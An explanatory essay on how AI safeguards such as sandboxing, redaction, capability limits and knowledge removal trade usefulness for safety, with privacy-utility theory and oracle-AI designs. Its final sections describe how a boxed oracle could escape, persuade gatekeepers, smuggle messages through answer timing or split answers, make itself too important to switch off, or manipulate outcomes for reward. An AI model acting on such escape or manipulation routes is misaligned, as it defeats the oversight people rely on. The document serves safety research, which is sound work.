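# When AI Safeguards Remove What the System Needs to Be Useful

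## What it means for a safeguard to remove what a task needs

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm, whether by its own action or through a user. Many safeguards take something away from the system: access to the outside world, information, freedom of action, or knowledge it learned in training. Useful work often depends on what was taken away, and in those cases the safeguard stops the work along with the harm.

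The usual example is a pair of scissors. It comes from *Safe but useless*, a page in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, last edited the page in June 2016. A manufacturer can make safety scissors only just sharp enough to cut paper, but a determined person can still do some damage with them. Encasing the blades in foam rubber would prevent that damage, but the scissors would no longer cut paper.

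### The pattern

A safeguard can prevent a harm by removing information or an affordance that the harm requires. An affordance is something a system can do in its setting, such as send an email or run code. If a useful task requires the same information or affordance, the safeguard makes that task impossible too. We call this shared requirement "coupling".

Removing X involves a trade-off only if both the harm and the task need X. If the harm can happen without X, the safeguard hinders the task without preventing the harm. The safeguard doesn't hinder a task that can be done without X.

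X often comes in degrees, as sharpness does. Let *t* be the least sharpness that cuts paper and *h* the least that injures a person. A blade of sharpness *s* is useful if *s* is at least *t*, and safe if *s* is below *h*. If *t* is less than *h*, a manufacturer can aim for the gap between them. Otherwise, every blade that cuts paper is also sharp enough to injure a person. Much of the disagreement over particular safeguards is about whether such a gap exists.

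*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, describes an early demonstration in which researchers took a tool for reducing the toxicity of molecules and, with trivial modifications, made it increase toxicity instead. Drug designers and poisoners both need a program that can tell toxic molecules from harmless ones. A safeguard that removed this ability would make the tool useless to a poisoner, but it would also leave the drug designer with a tool that may propose poisons by accident.

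### Four families of safeguard

Safeguards that work by removal fall into four broad families.

| Family | What it removes | Harm it targets | A task that needs the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing | Ways to reach or change things outside a restricted environment | The system deletes files or sends data to strangers | Repairing a fault on a live website |
| Redaction | Facts in the material the system receives | The system leaks or misuses private details | Explaining a patient's own test results to her |
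| Capability limits | Freedom to act strongly, widely or in unusual ways | A plan has large side effects that nobody foresaw | Solving a problem that has defeated the usual methods |
| Removal of knowledge | Part of what the system learned in training | A user gets help with a biological weapon | Developing a vaccine against the same pathogen |

Bengio and colleagues describe both a benefit and a drawback for two of these families. They write that sandboxing makes an AI system much easier to oversee, but that developers cannot always use it where the system has to act directly in the world. Retraining a system to suppress a dangerous capability can make it substantially safer, but also prevents some good uses of that capability.

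Safeguards remove capabilities because nobody can yet guarantee the better kind of safety that Arbital describes, in which an agent can do anything but chooses to do what its programmer wants. Bengio and colleagues report that one crowd-sourced effort collected over 60,000 successful attacks, each of which got a leading model to break its own developer's rules. The protection that comes from removing a capability doesn't depend on the system's choices. An AI with no network connection can't send email for an attacker, however cleverly the request is worded, but it can't send email for its owner either.

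### Where the removal happens

The families act on different parts of an AI system. A language model is a program that produces text by passing its input through a very large set of numbers, called parameters ("weights" usually means the same thing). In pretraining, the first and largest training run, an algorithm adjusts the parameters over billions or trillions of examples until the model predicts its data well. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is a smaller, later round of training that adjusts the parameters further, for instance on a collection of radiological images or on human ratings of the model's answers. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

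Information about viruses is spread through the patterns a model learned in training, so there is no single entry to delete. A developer who wants it gone has to leave the relevant texts out of the training data, arrange the training so that the information collects in a removable part of the model, or train the finished model again to suppress it.

Sandboxing and redaction don't change the model's parameters; redaction changes the input text. Sandboxing matters most for agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps instead of only answering. Developers build an agent by connecting a model to tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a computer's controls, and adding software that lets it plan, act and look at the results. A sandbox limits what those tools can reach or change. Capability limits can also apply to the tools, or to how the system chooses among possible plans.

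Developers have fewer ways to safeguard an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and retrain its parameters, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Filters and sandboxes sit outside the parameters, so a person who downloads the model can run it without them, and a little fine-tuning can undo its training to refuse. That leaves removing knowledge from the parameters themselves, which appeals to developers of open models even when it clearly makes the model less useful to legitimate users. A determined user can still try to train the knowledge back in.

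### The wider alignment tax

Making an AI system safe almost always brings some extra burden, most of which has nothing to do with coupling. This burden is usually called the alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a discussion forum for AI alignment, defines it as what is added by making sure an AI system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. This may be developers' time, computing power or lost performance. The tax ranges from "No Tax", where safety doesn't reduce performance at all, to "Max Tax", where making the system safe destroys all its performance, as with the foam-rubber scissors.

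In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from the winter of 2022–23, Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into worse performance, the expense of the safety work itself, and delay before release. He suggested measuring the first by how much extra computing the safer model needs, at the time of use, to match the unsafe one's performance. If the safer model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%.

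Leike's unit also gives a rough test for coupling, which is whether more computing power can restore the system's ability to do the task. Where it can, even a huge tax may be bearable. Leike imagines AI systems doing safety research whose cost, before any tax, is 1% of the cost of developing the next model. A tax of 1,000% would bring that to 11%, which a company could afford. But an agent cut off from the internet cannot look up today's share price, however much computing power it has, because it lacks access to the information.

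Anthropic's classifiers, which watch conversations with its Claude models and block dangerous ones, have a drawback that is almost entirely extra computing. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, published by Anthropic in January 2026, reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get around safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computing by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The newer version runs a check that needs very little computing on every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. It adds about 1% to computing, and in a month of live traffic it refused 0.05% of harmless queries, or one in every 2,000. Neither version removes any of the model's knowledge, but a person whose harmless query is refused still doesn't get the answer.

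People usually report the alignment tax as an average over many tasks, which can hide coupling between one task and one harm. A developer could remove virology from a model, see its average score on general tests barely move, and report a low tax, even though the model would be close to worthless to a virologist.

The tax can also be negative. Leike notes that safety training sometimes raises scores, and that people on average preferred the answers of a fine-tuned OpenAI model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of an ordinary one with 175 billion. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) conclude that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and should not assume that improving one must reduce the other. Their passage on the tax relies on only five studies, which measure different things, so it supports their advice about measurement more than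 it supports general optimism about the tax.

### Fundamental and contingent coupling

Where coupling does exist, it matters a great deal whether a different design could remove it. Suppose a householder is at work and wants a plumber to fix the kitchen sink. A plumber who can work freely on the pipes can fix the sink or flood the kitchen. If the repair requires that freedom and nobody is there to watch, no lock or key can allow the repair while preventing the flood. This coupling is fundamental, meaning that no design can remove it under these assumptions.

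Now suppose the householder has only one key, which opens both the front door and the study where the passports are kept, and so refuses to give it to the plumber. The sink stays broken, even though fixing it never required access to the study. A separate lock on the study door would solve the problem. Here the useful access and the risky access are tied together only because the safeguard is blunt or because of how the particular system is built, and a better design can reduce the overlap.

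The phrase "under the stated assumptions" carries a lot of weight. For a long time a table saw that could cut wood could cut fingers, and anyone would have called that unavoidable. Some manufacturers now sell saws that run a small electrical signal through the blade. Skin draws the signal off, dry wood mostly does not, and a brake stops the blade within milliseconds. The teeth are as sharp as before. What gave way was an assumption nobody had bothered to state, that a saw cannot tell a finger from a plank. (Wet wood can trigger the brake too. In AI the matching error, a harmless request that a safeguard blocks, is a false positive.)

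One working design is enough to show that a coupling is contingent, but showing that it is fundamental requires fixing the assumptions and ruling out every design that meets them. Such proofs exist only for some precisely stated settings. A long run of failed designs suggests that a coupling is fundamental but doesn't prove it.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, supply a working design for one such loss. They gave safety training to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and its score on a test of following instructions fell from 64.33 to 51.94. Refusing to help with a crime does not obviously require getting worse at following instructions, and Sun and colleagues suspected the training procedure. Each training step shifts the parameters along a direction, the gradient *g*, chosen to improve safety. Part of that shift can disturb parameters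 that support general skills. Their method estimates the directions that matter for general skills from a few hundred ordinary examples, collects them in a matrix *U* whose columns are perpendicular and of length one, and subtracts the overlap from every safety step:

*g*′ = *g* − *U*(*U*ᵀ*g*)

With this change, the model scored 97.14 on a test of refusing harmful requests, slightly higher than the 95.53 under ordinary safety training. Its instruction score ended at 63.96, almost where it began, so nearly all of the earlier loss was avoidable.

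The new method worked less well on the second model, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Ordinary safety training lowered its instruction score from 67.28 to 43.25, and the new method raised it only to 57.67 while lowering the refusal score from 99.87 to 94.48. The remaining loss might be fundamental, or another method might recover it. Sun and colleagues list other possible causes, including the choice of training data and badly calibrated refusals.

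### "Safe but useless"

Critics often object that a safety proposal is safe but useless. Arbital describes this objection as applying to a measure that makes an AI safe only when developers enforce it so strictly that the AI also becomes useless.

The objection that a safeguard removes what a task needs is useful because safety alone is easy to achieve. Yudkowsky's ideal model of a safe but useless agent is a rock. Any proposal can be as safe as a rock if it removes enough, so its designer must also name a job the system could still do. Foam-covered scissors could perhaps cut clay, but Yudkowsky argues that this is no defence unless somebody can name something very useful that comes of cutting clay. He makes the same complaint about an AI that is only allowed to report whether a theorem has a proof. A designer who can't name such a use is better off finding that out before spending years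 on the safeguard.

But critics also make the charge too early, judging all designs by one. Someone who dismissed Anthropic's classifiers because of their 23.7% computing overhead would have been judging a first version. A critic who sees an agent fail in a sandbox with no network access makes the same mistake by concluding that useful agents can't work in sandboxes, without asking whether the task needed the whole internet or only two websites.

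The word "useless" can also mislead. Yudkowsky was asking whether a restricted superintelligence could do enough good to save the world, and nearly everything fails that test. A clinic that wants its letters summarised needs much less, and a heavily restricted system may easily provide it.

Arbital puts the burden on the proposer to say what valuable work the system can still do under the safeguard. That seems right as far as it goes, but a critic who claims that no finer design exists also needs to support that claim, with a proof under stated assumptions if there is one, and otherwise with some account of which designs people have tried and why they failed.

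## When useful information cannot be separated from harmful information

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to book follow-up appointments. The system needs some information from each patient's record, but the record also includes the diagnosis, which the hospital doesn't want to spread. Three tests help a designer determine whether a safeguard can give the system what it needs and withhold the rest.

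The sufficiency test is whether a smaller piece of information is enough for the task. To book an appointment, for example, the system needs the name of a clinic and a range of dates, but not the diagnosis.

The leakage test is whether the useful information reveals the harmful information. If a clinic treats only HIV, its name reveals a patient's diagnosis about as surely as the medical record would.

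The recognition test is whether any information available to the safeguard can distinguish good use from bad. A patient's daughter and a blackmailer may send the same question about the same appointment. If the system has only the question to go on, it must answer both or neither.

If a smaller piece of the information is enough and doesn't reveal the secret, the coupling is contingent and the hospital should send only that piece. If even the smallest sufficient piece reveals the secret, the hospital can still release it selectively, provided the safeguard can identify legitimate requests. If selective release also fails, the coupling is fundamental under the assumptions behind these answers.

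### Sending less

Data protection law already contains a version of the sufficiency test. In *SoK*, a review of the research, Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) describe the principle of data minimisation, which is to collect only the data strictly necessary for a task. The principle underlies the main European and Californian privacy laws, and violations have led to fines of hundreds of millions of dollars. *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (2024) turns it into an optimisation problem, which is to delete as many entries from a dataset as possible while a model trained on the rest performs about as well as before. Nobody can solve this exactly for datasets of realistic size, so practitioners approximate. The paper rightly treats privacy as a separate question, because a small dataset can still reveal a lot.

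In *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, Xu and Ayday (2026) measured how often household robots in simulated homes completed their tasks and how much their messages revealed. A robot builds a detailed picture of a home, and other programs, some of them in the cloud, need parts of it. When the task is to go to a particular object, the obvious approach is to name the object in the message. Xu and Ayday instead had the robot's own software find the object and send only the region where the object stood. The robot still succeeded 99.5% of the time. An attacker trying to infer the type of object scored 0.077, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 1.000 when the message included the name.

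The results for navigation were less encouraging. Xu and Ayday compared three kinds of map, none of which labelled objects. The robot completed all 1,000 test trips with each kind, by routes of the same quality. They then gave an attacker a distorted copy of a map and asked which of 20 homes it came from, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time. The attacker was right 97% of the time with exact coordinates, 53.2% with coordinates rescaled to hide the home's position and size, and 78.2% with only a network of connected points and no coordinates. The network contained the least explicit information but leaked more than the rescaled map, although this order reversed in a second set of simulated houses. The amount of information a designer deletes apparently doesn't reliably predict how much an attacker can still infer.

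Measured leakage also depends on the attacker. An attacker who used only part of the information in the exact map scored 0.405 at detecting whether a home held privacy-sensitive objects, while one who could use the whole map scored 0.928. A designer who tests only the weaker attack may approve a system that leaks too much.

Whether a safeguard can distinguish malicious requests from honest ones depends on the information it receives. If that information is identical for both, a rule that blocks 30% of malicious requests will also block 30% of honest ones. Attackers have a strong incentive to imitate honest users.

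### Two bits

The leakage test has an exact answer in the smallest case, a record of two bits that are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The task needs bit A, and bit B is secret. If the bits are independent, releasing A provides what the task needs and reveals nothing about B, so an adversary can still guess B correctly only half the time.

Now suppose B equals A 90% of the time. An adversary who sees A will guess that B is the same and be right 90% of the time. One obvious safeguard is noise, so let the safeguard flip A with probability *p* before releasing it. The task then gets the right value with probability 1 − *p*. The adversary, who guesses that B equals the released bit, is right when the bits agree and no flip occurred, or when they disagree and a flip did occur:

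0.9(1 − *p*) + 0.1*p* = 0.9 − 0.8*p*

Reducing the adversary's accuracy to 60% requires *p* = 0.375, which also reduces the task's accuracy to 62.5%. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so the noise removes three quarters of each one's advantage over guessing. The task's advantage falls from 50 percentage points to 12.5, and the adversary's falls from 40 to 10.

No other way of adding noise would help as long as the safeguard uses only A. Anyone who can guess A from the released data with accuracy *u* can use the same guess for B and will be right with probability 0.1 + 0.8*u*. Limiting accuracy on B to 60% therefore limits *u* to 62.5%.

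A safeguard that sees both bits can do better. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (Wang, Basciftci and Ishwar, 2017) solves a general version of this problem. Under its best rule, the safeguard releases A unchanged when the two bits differ, because the true value of A then misleads the adversary about B. When the bits agree, the safeguard flips A one time in three. The adversary is right only when the bits agree and A is not flipped, which happens 60% of the time. The task gets the correct value of A in those cases and in the 10% of cases where the bits differ, for a total of 70%.

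| Adversary's accuracy on B | Task's best accuracy if the safeguard sees only A | Task's best accuracy if it sees both bits |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 82% | 90% | 92% |
| 70% | 75% | 80% |
| 60% | 62.5% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |

Some of the loss from plain noise was avoidable, because it came from protecting the secret without looking at it. The rest is unavoidable under these assumptions. The bits differ only 10% of the time, so anyone who can guess A with accuracy *u* can guess B with accuracy at least *u* − 0.1. Safeguards often have no access to the secret, so *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off With and Without Direct Access* (2022) treats the cases with and without access as separate problems.

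The figures also assume that the adversary knows the bits agree 90% of the time. Duan, Xu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Privacy-Utility Trade-Offs Against Limited Adversaries* that an adversary who misjudges the correlation makes worse inferences on average, and that a designer can exploit this mistake. Relying on the mistake seems risky, since the adversary may later learn the true figure.

Real systems can have the same tradeoff as the noisy bit. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026) examined models that interpret EEG recordings of brain activity. Adding noise during training had almost no effect on the leakage of personal attributes at the milder settings. Only the strongest setting reduced the leakage, and by then accuracy on the intended task had collapsed.

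In *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026), a device runs the first part of an image model and sends a server a selection of the resulting numbers. The positions it selects depend on the image, and they account for most of the information leaked about it. Using the same positions for every image stopped that leak but lowered accuracy from 44% to 11%, because the server had relied on the information in the positions. A server adapted to fixed positions might recover the accuracy, so the loss may not be an inherent result of removing the leak.

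### Least privilege

In 1975, the computer security researchers Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder proposed that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A program that prints documents, for example, should not have access to email. This rule is easy to apply when privileges are separate actions that an administrator can grant one by one. It is harder to apply to information, because one fact can reveal another.

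Several machine learning researchers hoped to apply the principle of least privilege to the data that people send to online services. A user's phone would convert a photograph into a representation, a list of numbers computed by a model, and send only that. With the right training, the representation would contain only what the service needed. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) were the first to define this goal precisely, and they proved that it cannot be achieved in many realistic settings.

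Call the photograph *X*, the representation *Z*, and the label that the service wants to predict *Y*; the label might be whether the person is smiling. Stadler and colleagues measure utility by how much *Z* improves a guess at the label:

utility = log₂ (chance of guessing *Y* from *Z* ÷ chance of guessing *Y* without it)

If half of all people in the photographs are smiling, and *Z* lets the service guess correctly 90% of the time, the ratio is 1.8 and the utility is about 0.85 bits. (They also prove their results for another common measure, mutual information.)

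Leakage about some other attribute *S*, such as the person's age group, is the improvement that *Z* brings to an adversary who already knows the label:

leakage = log₂ (chance of guessing *S* from *Z* and *Y* ÷ chance of guessing *S* from *Y* alone)

A representation satisfies the least-privilege principle with parameter γ if this leakage is at most γ for every possible attribute, including ones nobody has thought of. When γ = 0, the representation reveals nothing beyond the label.

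The comparison starts from an adversary who knows the answer, *Y*, because a user of the service has to reveal at least that. Stadler and colleagues call what people can infer from the answer alone "fundamental leakage", and no choice of representation can remove it. This leakage can be large. If A is the label in the two-bit example, releasing only A satisfies the principle perfectly, with γ = 0, but the adversary still guesses B correctly 90% of the time.

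The same thing happens, more weakly, in LFWA+, a set of 13,143 face photographs labeled with many attributes. The labels "Attractive" and "Male" correlate at −0.31. A service that only judges attractiveness therefore also gets some information about gender, which its users may not expect. Stadler and colleagues suggest that providers test for leaks of especially sensitive attributes and tell users the results, since nobody could list every attribute that an answer might reveal.

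### The theorem and its proof

The main result, Theorem 2, concerns leakage beyond this unavoidable minimum. It assumes a strictly positive posterior, meaning that for any photograph, every label has some chance of being correct. Under this assumption, no representation can both satisfy the least-privilege principle with parameter γ and have utility greater than γ. For example, if *Z* multiplies the service's chance of guessing the label by 1.8, it also multiplies an adversary's chance of guessing some other attribute by at least 1.8, even though the adversary already knew the label.

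The assumption is plausible for questions like whether someone is smiling, since two people may label the same faint grin differently, but it fails for questions like whether a number is even.

*Z* reveals information about the smile only through the photograph, so its utility for the smile cannot exceed its worst-case leakage about the photograph. Knowing the label would normally leave an adversary less to learn, because it would rule out some photographs, but the proof assumes that it rules out none. A photograph of a scowling man is unlikely under the label "smiling" but still possible. The worst-case measure depends only on which photographs are possible, not on how likely they are, so knowing the label doesn't reduce it. The worst-case leakage beyond the label is therefore still at least as large as the utility.

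How worrying this is depends on the "some other attribute", which can be a strange one. Suppose there are only two photographs, equally common. People label the first "smiling" 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, and the representation *Z* reveals which photograph the user has. *Z* raises the service's accuracy on the label from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8. An adversary would naturally want to know which photograph it is, but an adversary who knows the label can already guess that correctly 90% of the time. *Z* raises this only to 100%, a factor of 1.11.

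Reaching the promised 1.8 requires an invented attribute, such as a ticket numbered from one to ten attached to every record. Given the label, the more likely photograph comes with a ticket chosen at random from one to nine, and the other photograph always comes with ticket ten. An adversary who knows only the label guesses the ticket correctly 10% of the time. Knowing the photograph as well doubles that to 20%. The definition counts this as a leak because it covers attributes that involve chance, but probably no one would mind.

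### What the experiments add

The experiments matter because the theorem alone doesn't show that a useful representation leaks anything people care about. Stadler and colleagues chose 12 attributes from LFWA+, favouring subjective ones to suit their assumption. For each attribute, they trained an image model to predict it and used the output of the model's last layer as the representation. An adversary that had its own labelled set, a fifth of the photographs, then tried to infer the other attributes from that representation. They repeated each experiment five times and averaged the results.

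For each of the 12 tasks, the representation leaked more about at least one other attribute than it helped with the task, by Stadler and colleagues' measure. Representations trained to detect smiling, for example, improved guesses about whether a person was white. The researchers then retrained the models with a penalty for revealing the attribute that had leaked most. That attribute became harder to infer, but each time the adversary could find another that still leaked more than the representation helped with the task. The researchers call this a "whack-a-mole" effect.

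The pattern also appeared with other model designs and with 5.2 million Texas hospital records. On census data, an income-prediction model trained to hide sensitive information still leaked more than it helped for two of the four attributes tested.

These are real attributes, unlike the tickets, but the comparison is weak because it uses ratios. If 80% of people share the same label, even a perfect representation can improve the chance of guessing it correctly by a factor of only 1.25, and a modest leak about a more evenly divided attribute will exceed that. An attribute can therefore leak "more than the utility" without leaking very much. The experiments make a good case that representations carry unintended information, but a weaker case that the amount is always serious.

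Some researchers had hoped that least-privilege learning would sacrifice less utility than differential privacy, an established method that adds enough noise to limit how much a release can reveal about any one record. Stadler and colleagues showed that least-privilege learning has the same upper limit on utility as the variant of differential privacy in which users add the noise themselves, so under their assumption it doesn't offer that advantage.

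### Releasing only the answer

The theorem has two exceptions, and both matter in practice. The first is when the label is a deterministic function of the input, meaning that each input has exactly one correct label. For example, a website that must exclude children has to check whether a visitor is over 18. The visitor's phone can work that out from a date of birth and send only "yes" or "no". The website receives no information about the date beyond what the answer implies, so the least-privilege principle holds perfectly.

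This also helps with questions that are not clear-cut. Suppose the phone runs the smile detector itself and sends the single word "smiling". Under the theorem this is still a leak, because the true label is uncertain and the model's answer is further evidence about the photograph. But surely a user of the service agrees to reveal the model's answer rather than the true label, and a fixed model always gives the same answer for a given photograph. If *Y* stands for that answer, sending only that satisfies the principle with γ = 0. The theorem is then mainly a warning about sending rich representations where a bare answer would do, which brings it close to the sufficiency test.

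Releasing only the answer requires a phone that can produce it. Many companies keep their models on their own servers, because the models are too large for a phone or because the company doesn't want to share them, so the user has to send more information than the answer. Releasing only the answer also doesn't prevent fundamental leakage. For example, a hospital that sends only the name of the HIV clinic still discloses the diagnosis.

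### Hiding one named secret

The theorem is about hiding every attribute except the label. Most safeguards are meant to hide something narrower, such as one diagnosis or one dangerous procedure, and doing so may make the system only slightly less useful.

Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, proved a lower bound on the cost for a secret with two values, such as whether a person is over 40. The secret divides people into two groups. Let *d* measure how much the mix of task labels differs between the groups, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, and let *v* be the adversary's advantage in telling the groups apart, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect. When *v* is at most *d*², the task's error rates in the two groups satisfy

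error₁ + error₂ ≥ ½(*d* − √*v*)²

If both groups have the same mix of labels, as with two independent bits, *d* is zero and so is the lower bound on error. For the bits that agree 90% of the time, *d* is about 0.73, so the task's average error must be at least 13% when B is completely hidden. The true minimum, from the last row of the table above, is 40%, so the bound is correct but loose.

Zhao and colleagues also tested nine training methods on census records and photographs of faces. Adding general-purpose noise tended either to remove the task information along with the information meant to stay secret, or to leave both in place. Methods that trained the representation against an adversary that tried to recover the specific secret kept more accuracy for a given level of protection.

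Later experiments support this. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that accuracy fell significantly for attributes that correlate strongly with private ones, such as gender and facial features, but was good for loosely related ones, such as gestures. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024), which measures leakage about one chosen secret, found that released data could keep some of its usefulness even when guaranteed to leak nothing about that secret. Partial protection can also reduce usefulness. When Xu and Ayday blurred the shapes of obstacles, the attacker's score at identifying objects fell from 0.704 to 0.556, but the robot's score at detecting collisions also fell, from 1.000 to 0.950.

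How well a designer can protect a secret therefore depends heavily on whether it can be identified in advance. *Tunable Measures for Information Leakage and Applications to Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs* (Liao, Kosut and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes data with clearly defined sensitive parts, such as a census, from data like smartphone sensor readings or film ratings, where it is hard to predict what will be sensitive. For a census, a designer can check how closely the secret is correlated with the information the task needs, and perhaps protect it with little loss of usefulness. With sensor readings, the designer is closer to the situation in the theorem. In both cases, what the recipient already knows can turn a harmless detail into a disclosure.

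In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) have since extended least privilege from data to the abilities of language models, "insofar as fundamental limits permit", citing Stadler and colleagues for the limits. They rebuild parts of a model as a stack of components in a fixed order, so that an operator can decide how many components the model may use for each request. With fewer components, the model can carry out fewer of its internal computations. In a model with half a billion parameters, they found settings that lowered scores in chemistry, or in both chemistry and biology, without lowering scores elsewhere.

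That case is easy because the target is named and the model's other abilities don't much depend on it. But chemistry is a whole subject, and a setting that suppresses it hinders a student as much as a poisoner. To treat them differently, the operator has to choose a setting based on the request and whatever else it knows about the user, which is the recognition test again. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that the method's effectiveness depends on those signals, and that clever prompting or further training might restore the suppressed abilities.

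## Confining an AI to a narrow answer

A phone can protect its owner's privacy by confirming that the owner is over 18 and sending nothing else. Some alignment researchers have proposed restricting an AI's answers in the same way, but to protect people from the AI.

An oracle is an AI that answers questions and does nothing else. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle far more intelligent than any person, and cautiously concluded that such an oracle would probably be safer than an AI that was free to act.

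Oracle AIs are appealing partly because people can agree on what a safe one is. Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, points out that libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build an autonomous AI around different values, but would all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately.

### Why a perfect box isn't enough

The box in Armstrong's companion paper is a cage that blocks radio signals. It has no moving parts for the AI to control, and it could sit in a concrete bunker, surrounded by explosives that a gatekeeper can set off. Even if all of this works and only text on a screen leaves the box, an answer is useful only if somebody acts on it, and then the AI has changed something outside the box. The useful work and the harm both require influence over what people do.

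The AI might use that influence to persuade its gatekeeper to release it. Yudkowsky tested this by playing the AI in five informal games, in which the gatekeeper would earn $10 for keeping him in. He persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in three. So few games with such low stakes are weak evidence about a trained guard, although a superintelligence would presumably argue better than Yudkowsky. The AI might also supply a brilliant design with a flaw that no engineer notices. Or it might become so important to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off, which could happen even if all its answers were true.

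Whether an oracle would try any of this is less clear. LessWrong summarises an argument by Yudkowsky that every oracle has goals. On this account, an oracle must select the few correct beliefs from many incorrect ones, so it already has the goal of having correct beliefs. More computing power would help it do this, so it might turn all the matter outside its box into computers. That last step seems too quick, since a chess program selects one good move from many bad ones and doesn't try to acquire more hardware. The argument also works only if the oracle chooses its actions by how much they would improve its future answers, which some ways of training an oracle might produce and others might not.

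In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the oracle maximises its reward, that escape would bring the highest reward possible, and that at least one of the answers it could give would lead to its escape. They argue that a design that is safe under these worst-case assumptions should also be safe with a milder system, and they propose two designs.

### Choosing from a list

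The low-bandwidth oracle can give only answers from a fixed list that its operators have judged safe. A yes-or-no answer is one bit, and *n* bits allow 2ⁿ messages. Five bits allow 32 messages, and a careful person could consider them all in an afternoon. A 100-character message using only letters and spaces can take 27¹⁰⁰ forms, a 144-digit number, so nobody could vet them all.

The operators have to count every choice the oracle makes, including when it answers. If it can send its "yes" at any second in a period of about 17 minutes, it has 1,024 moments to choose from, and the timing carries another ten bits. Releasing every answer at a fixed time removes those extra bits. Information also accumulates over repeated questions. An oracle that can say only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" can still send 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) different sequences in 20 answers.

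Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore make the oracle's reward depend only on its next answer, so that it gains nothing by spreading a dangerous message across several answers. They also warn that splitting a long answer between two oracles can be dangerous. Suppose the operators trust messages of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which requires ten bits. The operators could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they start the second oracle. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a message that gets both released.

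A five-bit answer can still be useful. An investor could list 32 companies and ask the oracle whose shares will do best over the next week. If the chosen company ranks *r*th, the oracle's reward is (32 − *r*)/31, which is 1 for the best company and 0 for the worst. The oracle could also choose among research projects. Because it is hard to judge how good a choice was on its own, the operators would also fund a project picked at random and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

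In both cases, people had to write the list first. The oracle can pick the best of 32 research projects, but it can't propose another. Describing the structure of an antibiotic that no chemist has thought of would take a much longer message, and new ideas are a large part of what people would want from a superintelligence.

The five-bit limit makes persuasion much harder, but a short answer can still do a lot of harm when much depends on it. If a regulator asks which of 32 banks will fail first and publishes the reply, the oracle could name a sound bank. Depositors would rush to withdraw their money, the bank would fail, and the oracle would receive its full reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it.

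### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

The bank fails because the oracle profits from the effect of its own answer. The counterfactual oracle, Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, takes away that profit. After the oracle answers, a random process decides whether to erase the answer. Usually it doesn't. The oracle then gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only afterwards do the operators read what it wrote. When the process does erase the answer, no person ever sees it. An automatic system waits for the truth to emerge, compares it with a stored copy of the answer and pays the reward:

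*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

Here *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true value and *o* is the oracle's answer. *S* is a scoring rule that gives the highest average score to an oracle that states its honest expectation.

Suppose the question is the price of a share in three months, and the process erases 1% of answers. If nobody reads the answer, the price is equally likely to be 90 or 110. The score is 10,000 minus the square of the error. If people read a forecast of 100, nothing changes, but a forecast of 150 would set off enough buying to push the price to exactly 150.

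| Oracle's answer | Average reward if people read every answer and the oracle is always scored | Average reward for the counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,900 | 99 |
| 150 | 10,000 | 74 |

An ordinary oracle does best by announcing 150 and letting investors make it true. The counterfactual oracle does best by answering 100, because it earns a reward only when no investor sees the number. It also earns nothing by escaping after people read its answer. A lower erasure rate reduces every expected reward by the same factor, so it doesn't change which answer is best, but it slows learning. At a rate of 1%, a system that needs 1,000 scored answers to become accurate has to answer about 100,000 questions.

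Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the scheme on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company on course to earn 6 would therefore earn 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. An accurate published forecast would have been 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The network's error on unread predictions fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed too low, as the design implies. People who consult a counterfactual oracle learn what would have happened if they hadn't read its answer, which may differ from what will happen once they have.

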